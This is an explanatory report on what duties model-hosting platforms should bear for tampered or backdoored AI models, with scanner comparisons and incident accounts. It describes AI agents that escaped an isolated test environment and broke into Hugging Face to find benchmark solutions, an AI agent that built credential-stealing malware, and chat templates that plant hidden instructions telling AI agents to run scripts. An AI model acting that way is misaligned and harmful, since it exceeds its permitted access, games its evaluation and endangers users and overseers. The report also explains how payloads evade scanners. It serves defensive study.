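# What duties model hosting platforms should bear for tampered or backdoored models

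## What model hubs distribute and how a model can be tampered with

A model hub is a platform where people upload and download AI models. Hugging Face is by far the largest; others include ModelScope, Kaggle and Ollama. Hubs mainly distribute a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are learned in training and determine the model's output for a given input. Published weights are usually called open weights. A developer who publishes them gives up control over them, since anyone with a powerful enough computer can then run the model, train it further or pass on an altered copy.

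Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, classify hubs as a new form of user-generated content platform, descended from code-sharing sites such as SourceForge, which opened in 1999, and GitHub, which opened in 2008. Many hubs also let visitors try a model in the browser without downloading it. But unlike a video or a forum post, a downloaded model is then run, perhaps inside a company's product, often by someone who knows nothing about the uploader beyond an account name. This raises the question of what a hub should have to do when someone has altered a model for their own ends.

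That question matters mostly because Hugging Face is so large. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted 2,107,935 model repositories there, compared with 192,556 on OpenCSG and 68,736 on ModelScope, both Chinese hubs. PyTorch Hub, a short list maintained by the makers of PyTorch, had 26. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reports that by September 2026 Hugging Face had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, and that more than 200,000 companies were using it.

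Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave those figures on 3 September 2026 while announcing that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The deal has not closed, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that it still needed regulatory clearance. Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) relayed in October that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. Huang says Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models to the hub, with more than 500. If the sale goes through, any duty to check uploads would cover many from the hub's own parent company.

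### What a repository contains

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, which Hugging Face describes as a version-controlled folder. The hub keeps every earlier state of the files and a record of each change. The weights take up nearly all of the space. The repository usually also contains a configuration file, a short text file that gives the network's dimensions, such as the number of layers and their width. The loading software uses these dimensions to build a network of the right shape, then loads the weights into it.

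Some models also need custom Python code. When researchers invent a new component, the standard software can't build it, so they have to supply code that does. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total, and in 4.65% of those on ModelScope. The repositories with such code included DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025. To load one of these models with Hugging Face's library, a user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. The library then downloads the Python files and runs them with full system privileges, so they can read documents, open network connections or install programs.

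Language models also come with a chat template, a short script in a templating language called Jinja that most users never look at. A language model reads one continuous run of text, so the template puts the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and the model's earlier replies in order and adds the markers used in its training. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* explains that the template also arranges tool descriptions, the results of tool calls, and images or sound.

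Finally, hubs distribute a description page, or model card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the card should cover the model's intended uses, limitations, training data and test results. It can also name a base model from which the model was derived by fine-tuning (further training on new data), merging or compression. The hub displays this relationship on the model's page and lets users search by it. But the uploader fills in the base model field, so the displayed relationship is the uploader's claim.

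### Why some files can run code and others cannot

Pickle is Python's general-purpose format for saving an object to disk, and for years it was the normal way to store weights. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a pickle as a stack of instructions that Python carries out one after another to rebuild the object. One kind of instruction imports a function by name, and another, called REDUCE, calls that function with arguments taken from the file. These instructions normally rebuild arrays of numbers, but an attacker can use them to import `exec`, a function that runs any text as Python code, and pass it malicious code that runs when the victim loads the file. PyTorch now has a restricted mode that accepts little besides arrays and simple values, but in September 2025 Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* still called the use of pickle by major frameworks pervasive.

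Hugging Face built safetensors to prevent code from running when weights are loaded. A safetensors file has a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the arrays in JSON, a plain text format for structured data, followed by the raw numbers. The file holds no instructions, so loading it amounts to copying numbers into memory. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls it the default format for distributing models on the hub and elsewhere. However, the format protects only the weights file, and a repository can also contain a malicious Python file. A data-only format also can't compensate for flaws in the loading software. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined several mechanisms that promise safe loading of complete model objects, which is harder than loading only numbers. They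 found six previously unknown flaws that let an attacker run code, including some in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular framework whose files describe the model in JSON.

GGUF is the usual format for running a language model on one's own computer. A single file holds a header, a block of metadata, and the weights, which are usually compressed to save memory. Like safetensors, GGUF has no equivalent of pickle's instructions. But its metadata includes the chat template, a small script that the software running the model reads and applies automatically. In normal use the script cannot take over the computer, but it can change the text the model receives. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that changing the template takes only ordinary file-editing tools, with no retraining and no access to the machines where the model will run.

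### Three ways to tamper with a model

A tampered model is one that someone has altered, without telling its users, so that running it harms them or serves someone else. A hub's ability to detect the alteration depends on whether it is in readable code or text, in the claim about who published the model, or in the weights.

A malicious model file contains conventional malware or hidden instructions, regardless of how its weights behave. For example, an account might upload a model that transcribes Portuguese speech well but stores its weights in a pickle file. Among the file's instructions for rebuilding the arrays is one that fetches a small program and sends the user's saved passwords to a server abroad. Another account might upload a GGUF chatbot with a template that, whenever a user mentions bank transfers, adds a line telling the model to recommend a certain payment site.

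In both of these cases, a host can find the evidence by inspecting the files. It can list a pickle's imports and instructions without executing any of them, read the Python files, and compare the template with the one the original developer published. Deciding what the code is for is harder. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious, and tens of thousands of repositories ship code for good reasons. Siddiq and colleagues consider manual review impractical with thousands of new models a day.

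An impostor is a model that poses as a known publisher's. For example, a laboratory called Northlake might release a popular model, Northlake-7B, and a week later an account named "Northlake-AI" might offer "Northlake-7B-fast" with the laboratory's logo and a copy of its model card. The files may contain malware, a subtly altered model or, at first, nothing wrong at all. An exact copy under a false name is not yet a tampered model in the strict sense, but it gathers downloads and trust, and the uploader can swap the files later. The host's own records are better evidence of an impostor than the files alone. The host can check when the account opened, what else it has uploaded, whether an established account already uses nearly the same name, and whether the weights match the laboratory's own. If the real laboratory has never used the hub, the host has nothing to compare the upload with.

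An attacker can also impersonate a maintainer through the maintainer's real account. In one of Siddiq and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker steals a trusted maintainer's login and replaces the files in a widely used repository. The name, badge and download count are all authentic, so users have good reason to enable `trust_remote_code`. Cryptographically signing each change would help, unless the attacker also stole the signing key. Hugging Face cautions that even then, a signature shows where a file came from but not whether it is safe.

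A trained-in backdoor is hidden behaviour stored in a model's weights that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, someone could fine-tune an open coding model and publish it as an improvement. The model writes sound code on every test, but leaves a security hole when a request mentions a particular software company. If the uploader has used safetensors, added no Python files and kept the standard template, the host sees a valid file full of numbers. The host can tell that the numbers differ from the base model's, but that is true of every honest fine-tune, and neither the trigger nor its effect is written out in the file. To learn more, the host has to run the model or analyse its weights mathematically, and it does not know which input to try.

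The rigged template and the trained-in backdoor can look identical to a user, because in both cases a certain phrase triggers bad advice. But the host can read the template, which is a few lines of script, while the backdoor is spread through billions of parameters. A duty to inspect files could reasonably cover the template, but inspection would miss the backdoor.

These categories overlap. Siddiq and colleagues describe a "malicious fork", in which an attacker copies a harmless model, adds a payload to its code and presents the result as an enhanced version. If the attacker also uses the original publisher's name, the fork is an impostor that carries a malicious file. Someone can also tamper with a model outside the hub, in a mirror, a company proxy or a local cache. The hub's copy stays clean, so inspecting uploads would not detect the change.

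### What falls outside the definition

Openly modified models are not tampered models, even if they are unpleasant. In 2022 the researcher Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on a dataset of more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board and put it on Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Gorwa and Veale recount that the company had no content policy that fit the case and eventually blocked access to the model. Nobody who downloaded GPT-4chan was deceived about it. Uploaders of the many models labelled "abliterated" or "uncensored" are also open about having removed the tendency to refuse requests. People dispute whether hubs should carry such models, but they are disagreeing about what openly described models should be allowed to do. However, an uploader can disclose that refusals were removed and still hide a backdoor trigger.

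Models that are merely vulnerable don't count as tampered with either. Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit, a tool that looks for risky patterns in Python code, over the Hugging Face repositories with custom code and got at least one warning in 2,824 of them, or 7.7%. About 78% of the individual warnings concerned `assert` statements, a minor matter of style and robustness. The rest included real weaknesses that an attacker could exploit later, such as passwords written into the code, but these were introduced through carelessness, not malice. A model that is simply poor, that gives wrong answers or falls short of its advertised scores, has a quality problem. It can be hard for a host to tell carelessness from malice because both can produce the same line of code, such as a call that loads an untrusted pickle.

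### Who could act, and who has to

Five parties could prevent or limit the harm. The original developer can publish signed files for others to compare against. The uploader, who is often someone else, can state truthfully which model the upload derives from and what has changed. The hub can check uploads, warn about them and remove them. The maker of the loading software can block code from running unless the user requests it. The user can choose sources carefully and run unfamiliar models on an isolated machine.

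One organisation may fill several of these roles. Hugging Face runs the hub, develops the library with the `trust_remote_code` option and created safetensors, although the Linux Foundation now holds the safetensors trademark and governs the project. Since February 2026, Hugging Face has also employed the team behind llama.cpp, the program that made it practical to run language models on a home computer (Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). A hub in that position may protect more people by changing a default in the loading software than by adding another scan of uploads.

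Users currently bear much of the responsibility for security. Digregorio and colleagues judge that most frameworks and hubs address security "partially at best", often by shifting responsibility to whoever loads the model. According to Siddiq and colleagues, users trust the platform's defaults and a model's download count, platforms trust contributors to publish safely, and contributors depend on the platform to verify and isolate what they upload.

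Most of what hubs do about tampering is voluntary and they can stop doing it, whereas a court or regulator can enforce a legal duty. Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on every file and displays the imports of every pickle, but it describes its lists of safe and unsafe imports as best-effort and tells users that they are responsible for checking files. Gorwa and Veale, writing at the start of 2024, found hubs regulating themselves "without clear legal or policy guidance". Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open to every model builder and every make of chip is also voluntary, though it would become a legal duty if a competition authority made it a binding condition of approving the sale.

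## Recorded attacks through model hubs

The harmful uploads researchers have caught on model hubs carried their payloads in pickle files, Python scripts, chat templates and, in one recent case, the unused space at the end of a GGUF file. Many of the early ones seem to have been experiments by security researchers. By 2026 the uploaders were mostly trying to steal passwords, cryptocurrency or computing power.

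### From experiments to password theft

In early 2024 the software company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run harmful code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. Most were proofs of concept, which show that an attack works without doing much damage. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary of the findings, links one called goober2 and many of the others to KREONET, a South Korean research network, and suggests that security researchers may have made them. That count is therefore a poor measure of crime on the hub, though it shows that Hugging Face was hosting such files.

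The same summary describes an experiment by HiddenLayer, a security company. Hugging Face had a bot that converted pickle weights to safetensors, a safer format, and proposed the change to the model's owner. HiddenLayer built a malicious model that let it impersonate the bot. An attacker could have used this method to propose changes to any repository whose owner trusted the bot, and so replace models that other people had published. Using safetensors didn't prevent this, because the vulnerability was in the conversion service.

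Criminals have also used pickle files. The security company Rapid7 found model files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, which let a stranger control the victim's computer.

In May 2026 a repository impersonating OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. The repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, had a model card almost identical to the original's. It also contained a Python script that fetched a program to steal saved passwords and similar data from Windows computers. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the company's researchers identified the malware on 7 May, and the repository was downloaded more than 200,000 times before Hugging Face removed it. PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository* gives a reported figure of 244,000. Downloading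 the files infected a computer only if the user also ran the script.

### The fake Qwen2 models

A larger campaign began in September 2026. Pluto Security uncovered it and found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The uploader presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, a well-known family of open language models. The campaign targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards, which are also good for mining cryptocurrency.

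The attack worked only on users who had switched on `trust_remote_code`, and the malicious code ran before any weights loaded. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and removed any other miners it found. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server.

Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker accidentally left backup files in a test account. After it reported the accounts, Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted them. Within days another 19 repositories appeared, and the attacker later published a version that could break out of a container, the isolated environment many servers use to run such software. By the end of October Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but a copy under another account was still available. Hugging Face's automated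 scanners had raised no alarm because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code would do.

By 28 October the main repository had 28,412 downloads, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. The attacker's earnings suggest far fewer servers were infected. Pluto Security estimated that the main wallet received about $5,000, very little if thousands of graphics cards had been mining for weeks. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

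Other attackers have used the same disguise. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, a researcher writing as halaali198 describes a fake Qwen2 model that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine. Every scanner result on the model's page read "No issue" or "Queued".

### Models built by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 a new account uploaded llama-3.2-1b-tuned, supposedly a variant of the open Llama model. The repository's code collected passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded it and sent them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports JFrog's investigation. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 inside ARTEX, an automated hacking system. JFrog could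 not identify the person directing it.

The agent exposed itself by testing the payload on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload. The test published the agent's own API key and database password. Five hours later the same account, now renamed, uploaded mistral-7b-utterance. This upload had no weights, so there was no pickle file for a scanner to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code searched for settings resembling those of one model-serving platform, so the attacker may have had a specific target.

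Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day. Only two posed as models. Nine tested how loading software handles malformed files, and the other two were for receiving stolen data. JFrog found no sign that any real victim's data had arrived. The hub responded quickly, but the agent had needed only five hours to produce a second version that avoided the first one's most detectable feature.

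### Malspark's scan and the Mir2k files

Two days later, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five contained malicious GGUF files. All five were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated" models and came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid.

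Mir2k's two models each had a remote access trojan for Windows attached after the end of the weights. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts of the file listed in its header, so they ignored the extra data and the models worked normally. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. It could not start by itself, but the chat template contained an instruction for the model to open every answer with a particular command, which would unpack and start the trojan if a user copied and ran it.

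The three timdedid models were identical and contained no trojan. When a message included the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. This worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown. Security researchers had already shown in the laboratory that chat templates could carry hidden instructions, but Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that added a program to the end of the file and switched the template on days later.

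Three more accounts help date the events: *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), and *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Date in November 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Mir2k creates 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people were expecting | ThreatRoundup |
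| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads the two models, with the trojan in place and harmless templates | Cornelißen |
| 26 | Mir2k replaces both templates twice, about nine hours apart, which arms the files | Faisal |
| 26 | Malspark scans the hub | Düzgün |
| 27 | Malspark publishes its findings; all five models are online, with 2,428 downloads | Düzgün |
| 28 | Hugging Face has disabled all five; their downloads have reached 2,807 | Faisal |
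| 29 | Ollama still offers a copy of a timdedid model, with 173 downloads | Cornelißen |

Some reports describe the models as online and others as removed because they were written at different times. Hugging Face took the models down on 27 or 28 November, within about a day of Malspark's report. Between the report and the removal, the download counters rose by 379, although some of those downloads may have been by researchers collecting samples.

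Ollama was slower. Two days after the report came out, it was still distributing the file. Cornelißen found that the file's cryptographic fingerprint exactly matched the one in Malspark's analysis, so Ollama could have identified the file without any analysis of its own.

The sequence also affects when a host should run checks. A host that read the Mir2k templates only on the day of upload would have found nothing wrong with them. But the trojan was there from the start, and comparing the file's length with the length its header implies would have revealed the extra data on 22 November. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before the 26th has the trojan without the template that triggers it.

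### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

The most serious incident of the year was an attack on Hugging Face itself. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The AI agents escaped their isolated environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to look for them. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

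The agents got in by uploading a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers process datasets automatically, and two flaws in that process let this one run code on the servers. The upload harmed the hub before any user had downloaded it. This complicates proposals that hubs should test what they host, because running strangers' models to examine them gives attackers another way in unless the hub isolates those runs very carefully.

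Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. According to the disclosure, the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models and had verified that its published software packages were clean. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

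According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and took full control of at least one production machine. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They used signing material from Hugging Face's production systems to forge an access token, which let them download a private file from a user's account.

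The agents could almost certainly have altered some hosted models. Early in the attack, an agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had permission to write to the platform, and shared the credentials with other agents. Anyone with those credentials could presumably have changed the models those accounts controlled, under the owners' real names.

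The evidence is less direct for the rest of the hub. The agents modified one of Hugging Face's private source code repositories and proposed merging the change. OpenAI states that the proposal was closed and the change was never merged, released or put into production. The forged token shows that the agents could read at least one private file belonging to someone else, but not that they could overwrite other users' models.

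Both companies' accounts indicate that no such alteration happened. In the later reconstruction, as quoted by Schneier, Hugging Face states that the agents accessed the contents of five customer datasets, all apparently related to the benchmark, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. This is firmer than its statement of 16 July, when it was still investigating. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* separates what the models did from what the systems permitted. The agents were looking for benchmark solutions and had no reason to tamper with anyone's weights, but an intruder with the same access and a different aim might have tried.

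### What download counts and scans leave out

Nobody has established how many people these attacks harmed. A download counter can count the same person several times, and it can include automated systems that download a file but never run it. The title of Malspark's report describes 2,428 downloads as "2400+ Victims", although its text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Attackers also have a reason to inflate the numbers, because a high count makes a repository look trustworthy and helps it trend. The 200,000 or more downloads of the fake Privacy Filter may therefore reflect the attacker's promotion of it as much as its reach.

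The number of attacks is equally uncertain, but the recorded count is probably too low. Malspark's scan found five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories, but it looked only for manipulated templates and data hidden in GGUF files. It did not search for every kind of malicious Python code, the method used in the fake Qwen2 models and the AI agent's uploads. Luck played a part in the other discoveries. Pluto Security found its first wave through backups the attacker had forgotten, so a more careful attacker might still be undetected.

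Hugging Face detected the July breach itself, but outside security companies and researchers found all of the malicious models described here. Many of these companies and researchers sell or publish scanning tools, which gives them an interest in making the threat look large. What the public knows also depends on where they looked, which has mainly been Hugging Face.

Few trained-in backdoors have been confirmed on public hubs, and none of these attacks is known to have used one. This is only weak evidence that no others exist, because the investigators' methods would not have found them. Malspark did not test the behaviour stored in any model's weights, and the other investigators examined scripts, pickles and stolen data, which can be read directly.

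Another, more reassuring explanation is that attackers who want passwords or free computing power can get them with a short script, so they have little reason to train a backdoor. A backdoor would be more useful to an attacker who wanted to influence a model's answers unnoticed for months.

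## Scanning uploaded files for malicious code

A hub can scan uploads for malicious code by checking them against a list of forbidden functions, by allowing only functions on an approved list, or by running each model in isolation and recording what it does. Hugging Face mostly checks files against known threats, the approach that needs the fewest resources. The other hubs that researchers have examined document no automatic scanning.

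### From upload to label

Every upload to Hugging Face creates a commit, a recorded change to the repository, and each commit triggers scans. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, every file is scanned with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. The scan can take a few minutes. A file appears on the hub without a badge while its scan is unfinished or if the scan has failed. Cisco now supplies the hub with an updated ClamAV engine that has detection rules for model files.

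Pickles get a second check from PickleScan, which Hugging Face built with Microsoft, according to JFrog. It produces the list of imports that the hub shows next to the file, with suspicious ones highlighted. Digregorio and colleagues found that PickleScan used the file extension to identify pickles, and it labelled one malicious pickle with an unusual extension "not a pickle".

Hugging Face also shows scan results from outside companies. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, covers pickle and Keras exploits and draws on reports from researchers paid bounties for finding ways to attack models. JFrog's scanner parses any code it finds in a model file to check whether the code is harmful. In October 2025, VirusTotal, a service that collects antivirus verdicts, added its results and a link to the full report on each file (VirusTotal, 2025).

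The hub then labels the file with the most severe verdict. Digregorio and colleagues tested this system, with the company's permission, by uploading working exploits for the flaws they had found in model-loading software, along with harmless models for comparison. In one case only Protect AI detected an exploit, and because of this rule users still saw "Unsafe". But the same rule means that one scanner's mistake can get a harmless file flagged. Keras models can include a Lambda layer, which holds custom Python, and the hub marked models as "Unsafe" even when their Lambda layer did nothing.

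The results were worse for Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced as a safer way to save models made with scikit-learn, a popular Python library. None of the hub's scanners supported it. Protect AI returned "No issue" and JFrog returned "not a model", so two files that would open a command shell on the user's machine were labeled "Safe" when "Not checked" would have been accurate. In the researchers' survey, 39 of 53 practitioners said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that had scanning.

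These scanners also offer little protection against malicious Python files, the method used in the fake Qwen2 campaign. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two similar tools on repositories with custom code, and none of them flagged any code that runs on loading. The code may have been harmless, but the tools mainly inspect saved model files and don't analyse the surrounding Python. When they tried 7,657 general malware rules instead, 2,562 Hugging Face repositories matched at least one. About 83% of the matches came from a rule that recognises a 3D graphics file format.

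Siddiq and colleagues reviewed the hubs' documentation as of October 2025 and found no platform-level scanning on ModelScope, which only warned users about custom code after they had downloaded it. Digregorio and colleagues found that Kaggle doesn't document any malware or pickle scanning of users' models. It relies on standard formats and on the isolation of its cloud notebooks, which doesn't protect someone who runs the model at home. A hub may scan files without announcing it. Neither study covered Ollama, but its slow response to Malspark's report suggests that it wasn't checking its files against published fingerprints at the time.

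### Forbidden functions and permitted functions

PickleScan and Protect AI's open-source ModelScan check files against lists of functions that a model should have no reason to call, such as those that start another program. This is fast, and alarms are easy to explain because the tool can identify the function. But Trail of Bits points out that a reliable list would have to include every dangerous import from virtually every Python library, and nobody can compile such a list. Known evasions defeat static scanners, which examine a file without running it.

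Blocklists also flag harmless models. ModelScan forbids `getattr`, a common Python function that looks up part of an object by name, so it flags ordinary models that use it. Guardian tries to avoid such false alarms by analysing the code's structure. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes a check that follows the paths a pickle could take when it runs. This check still depends on someone having already worked out what makes a path dangerous.

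A scanner can instead use a list of permitted imports and reject any file that imports something else. Hugging Face's page on pickles suggested that the hub flag weights files as dangerous on this basis, and Trail of Bits has since built such a scanner into Fickling, its tool for analysing pickles. PyTorch's restricted loading mode applies the same principle on the user's computer, but with one fixed list for everybody. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles and found that 15.4% contained a model the restricted mode would refuse. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

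One of the rejected models, which finds names of people and places in English text, had more than a million downloads. Its library, flair, turns off the restricted mode so that its models will load. Hugging Face's scanner flagged some of the model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues could establish that the model was harmless only by reading its operations and then flair's source code, which few users would do.

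PickleBall automates that work by generating a separate list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find which kinds of object its models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. When a user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's normal pickle loader and blocks anything not on the list. In a test on 336 models, it stopped all 84 malicious ones and added about 2.6% to the loading time, but it also blocked 51 of the 252 harmless models (about 20%).

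That failure rate would make PickleBall hard to accept as a condition for publishing on a hub. PickleBall also runs on the user's machine, so a hub could recommend it or build it into its own library, but couldn't apply it to people who load files some other way. *SafePickle* (2026) also objects to safe loaders in general because they open the file, so an attack that gets past the restrictions reaches the user's computer, whereas a static scanner never runs the file.

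### Running the model and watching it

ModelShield, published in November 2026, ignores how a payload is written and looks at what it does. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, designed it to load and run each model as a user would. It supports 36 file formats and works as follows:

1. It identifies the format from the repository's metadata, the file extension and, where these are ambiguous, the first bytes of the file. It then generates a suitable input, such as a random image for a vision model or a short sequence of words for a language model.
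2. It loads the model in a separate process, with limits on memory, processor time and the number of programs the process can start. Wrappers around the machine-learning software's loading and running functions attach an identifier to each operation.
3. A monitor in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, records system calls. These are the requests a program makes to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. The monitor labels each call with the identifier of the operation that caused it, and the label carries over to any program the model starts.
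4. A classifier compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of attack, including password theft, cryptocurrency mining, ransomware and remote control.

The labels are needed because loading an ordinary model can produce thousands of system calls, most of them from the surrounding software. An earlier system looked only for suspicious calls, and Ali and Case report that 84% of the models it flagged were harmless. ModelShield instead looks for a connected sequence of calls. For example, it reports the theft of a login key only if the model opens the key file, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends a plausible amount of data there.

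Ali and Case ran ModelShield and several other tools on the 336 models from the PickleBall test. They also ran the static tools on 41 malicious models that ModelShield later found on Hugging Face.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged (of 252) | Share of the 41 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 75 | 16 | 29% |
| PickleScan | Forbidden functions | 79 | 16 | 56% |
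| Fickling | Permitted imports | 2 | 252 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | Static rules | 82 | 91 | 93% |
| PickleBall | Permitted functions | 84 | 51 | Not tested |
| ModelShield | Running the model | 47 | 0 | 100%, by selection |

Fickling did badly on the first set because it couldn't parse the archives in which PyTorch stores its pickles. ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 malicious models. Ali and Case argue that none of these misses was a mistake by the classifier. In 23 cases the payload ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing a message. Other models were broken, needed software that wasn't installed or worked only on Windows, and one contained no payload.

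The Windows cases are the serious ones for a hub. ModelShield runs on Linux, while the fake Privacy Filter and the Mir2k trojan both targeted Windows. ModelShield also doesn't list GGUF, the format of the Mir2k files. The Mir2k trojan required someone to copy a command out of the chat, which an automatic test run wouldn't do. A test can catch a model misbehaving, but malicious code can wait for a particular input or date, so a run without misbehavior is weak evidence that the model is safe.

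To avoid a repeat of the July breach, a hub that adopted this method would need to isolate its test machines from its other systems and keep passwords and keys off them.

### How many of the 41 were attacks

The 41 models came from a scan of 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. All 41 were on Hugging Face. The percentages in the last column of the table can mislead because the set includes only models that ModelShield flagged. ModelShield therefore scores 100% automatically, and the set omits any model that it missed but another tool would have caught.

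Ali and Case ran a fairer check on 10,000 of the models. They inspected all 565 alarms from the static scanners by hand and found eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had detected. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading software before their payload ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. The detection rate of five in eight comes from a small sample, but it is a better guide than 100%.

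Most of the 41 also seem to be tests. The names of 31 repositories contain "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept), and one account uploaded nine of them within a few weeks. Researchers have a reason to upload such files because some companies pay bounties for ways around their scanners. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real malware. One collected information about the user's system and sent it to outside servers. The other gave an attacker remote control of the machine and was downloaded 108 times in three days, although its account name contains "Testing".

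When Ali and Case looked, Hugging Face's scanner had flagged six of the 41 models and some of the files in a seventh. It had caught the model that sent out system information but not the one that gave remote control. A much simpler check would have exposed the second model by comparing the size of its weights file with the dimensions in its configuration. The model claimed to be a version of Qwen2, which should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes. This comparison takes almost no computing power.

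Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August. It scanned 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, and the researchers again singled out two as real malware. ModelShield detected one within an hour of upload and the other after three hours. Its main advantage may be speed, since outside researchers had taken days or weeks to notice many of the attacks described earlier.

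### What scanning a whole hub would cost

ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and 90% of scans finished within 35.5 seconds. Applied to the 3,273,389 public repositories that Malspark counted in November 2026, and assuming one model in each, those times give:

- 3,273,389 × 12.3 seconds ≈ 40 million seconds, or about 11,000 machine-hours
- 3,273,389 × 35.5 seconds ≈ 116 million seconds, or about 32,000 machine-hours

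The total is better estimated from the mean time of 17.8 seconds, which gives about 16,000 hours. A hundred machines could finish in a week. Hugging Face could afford that, though a small hub run by volunteers perhaps could not.

But the timings don't include downloads, and Ali and Case skipped files larger than 5 gigabytes, a limit that excludes many language models. If the average repository held only one gigabyte, a full scan would have to read more than 3 petabytes (3 million gigabytes). A hub already stores the files, while an outside researcher has to download them. Scanning only new uploads is a much smaller job. One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,900 models a day, so a handful of copies could keep up with the thousands that arrive each day.

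False alarms are likely to be the bigger burden. Suppose a scanner catches all 41 malicious models among the 105,000 from Hugging Face and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 1,050 harmless models. Only 41 of its roughly 1,091 alarms, under 4%, would be correct. If only the two real attacks count, about one alarm in 500 would be correct. Even counting all 41, the scanner would need a false alarm rate of about 0.04% for half its alarms to be correct.

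The assumed false alarm rate of 1% is lower than the rate Ali and Case measured for static tools. In their sample of 10,000 models, 557 of the 565 alarms were false, so the tools together wrongly flagged 5.6% of the models, and only 1.4% of their alarms were correct. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of about 1%.

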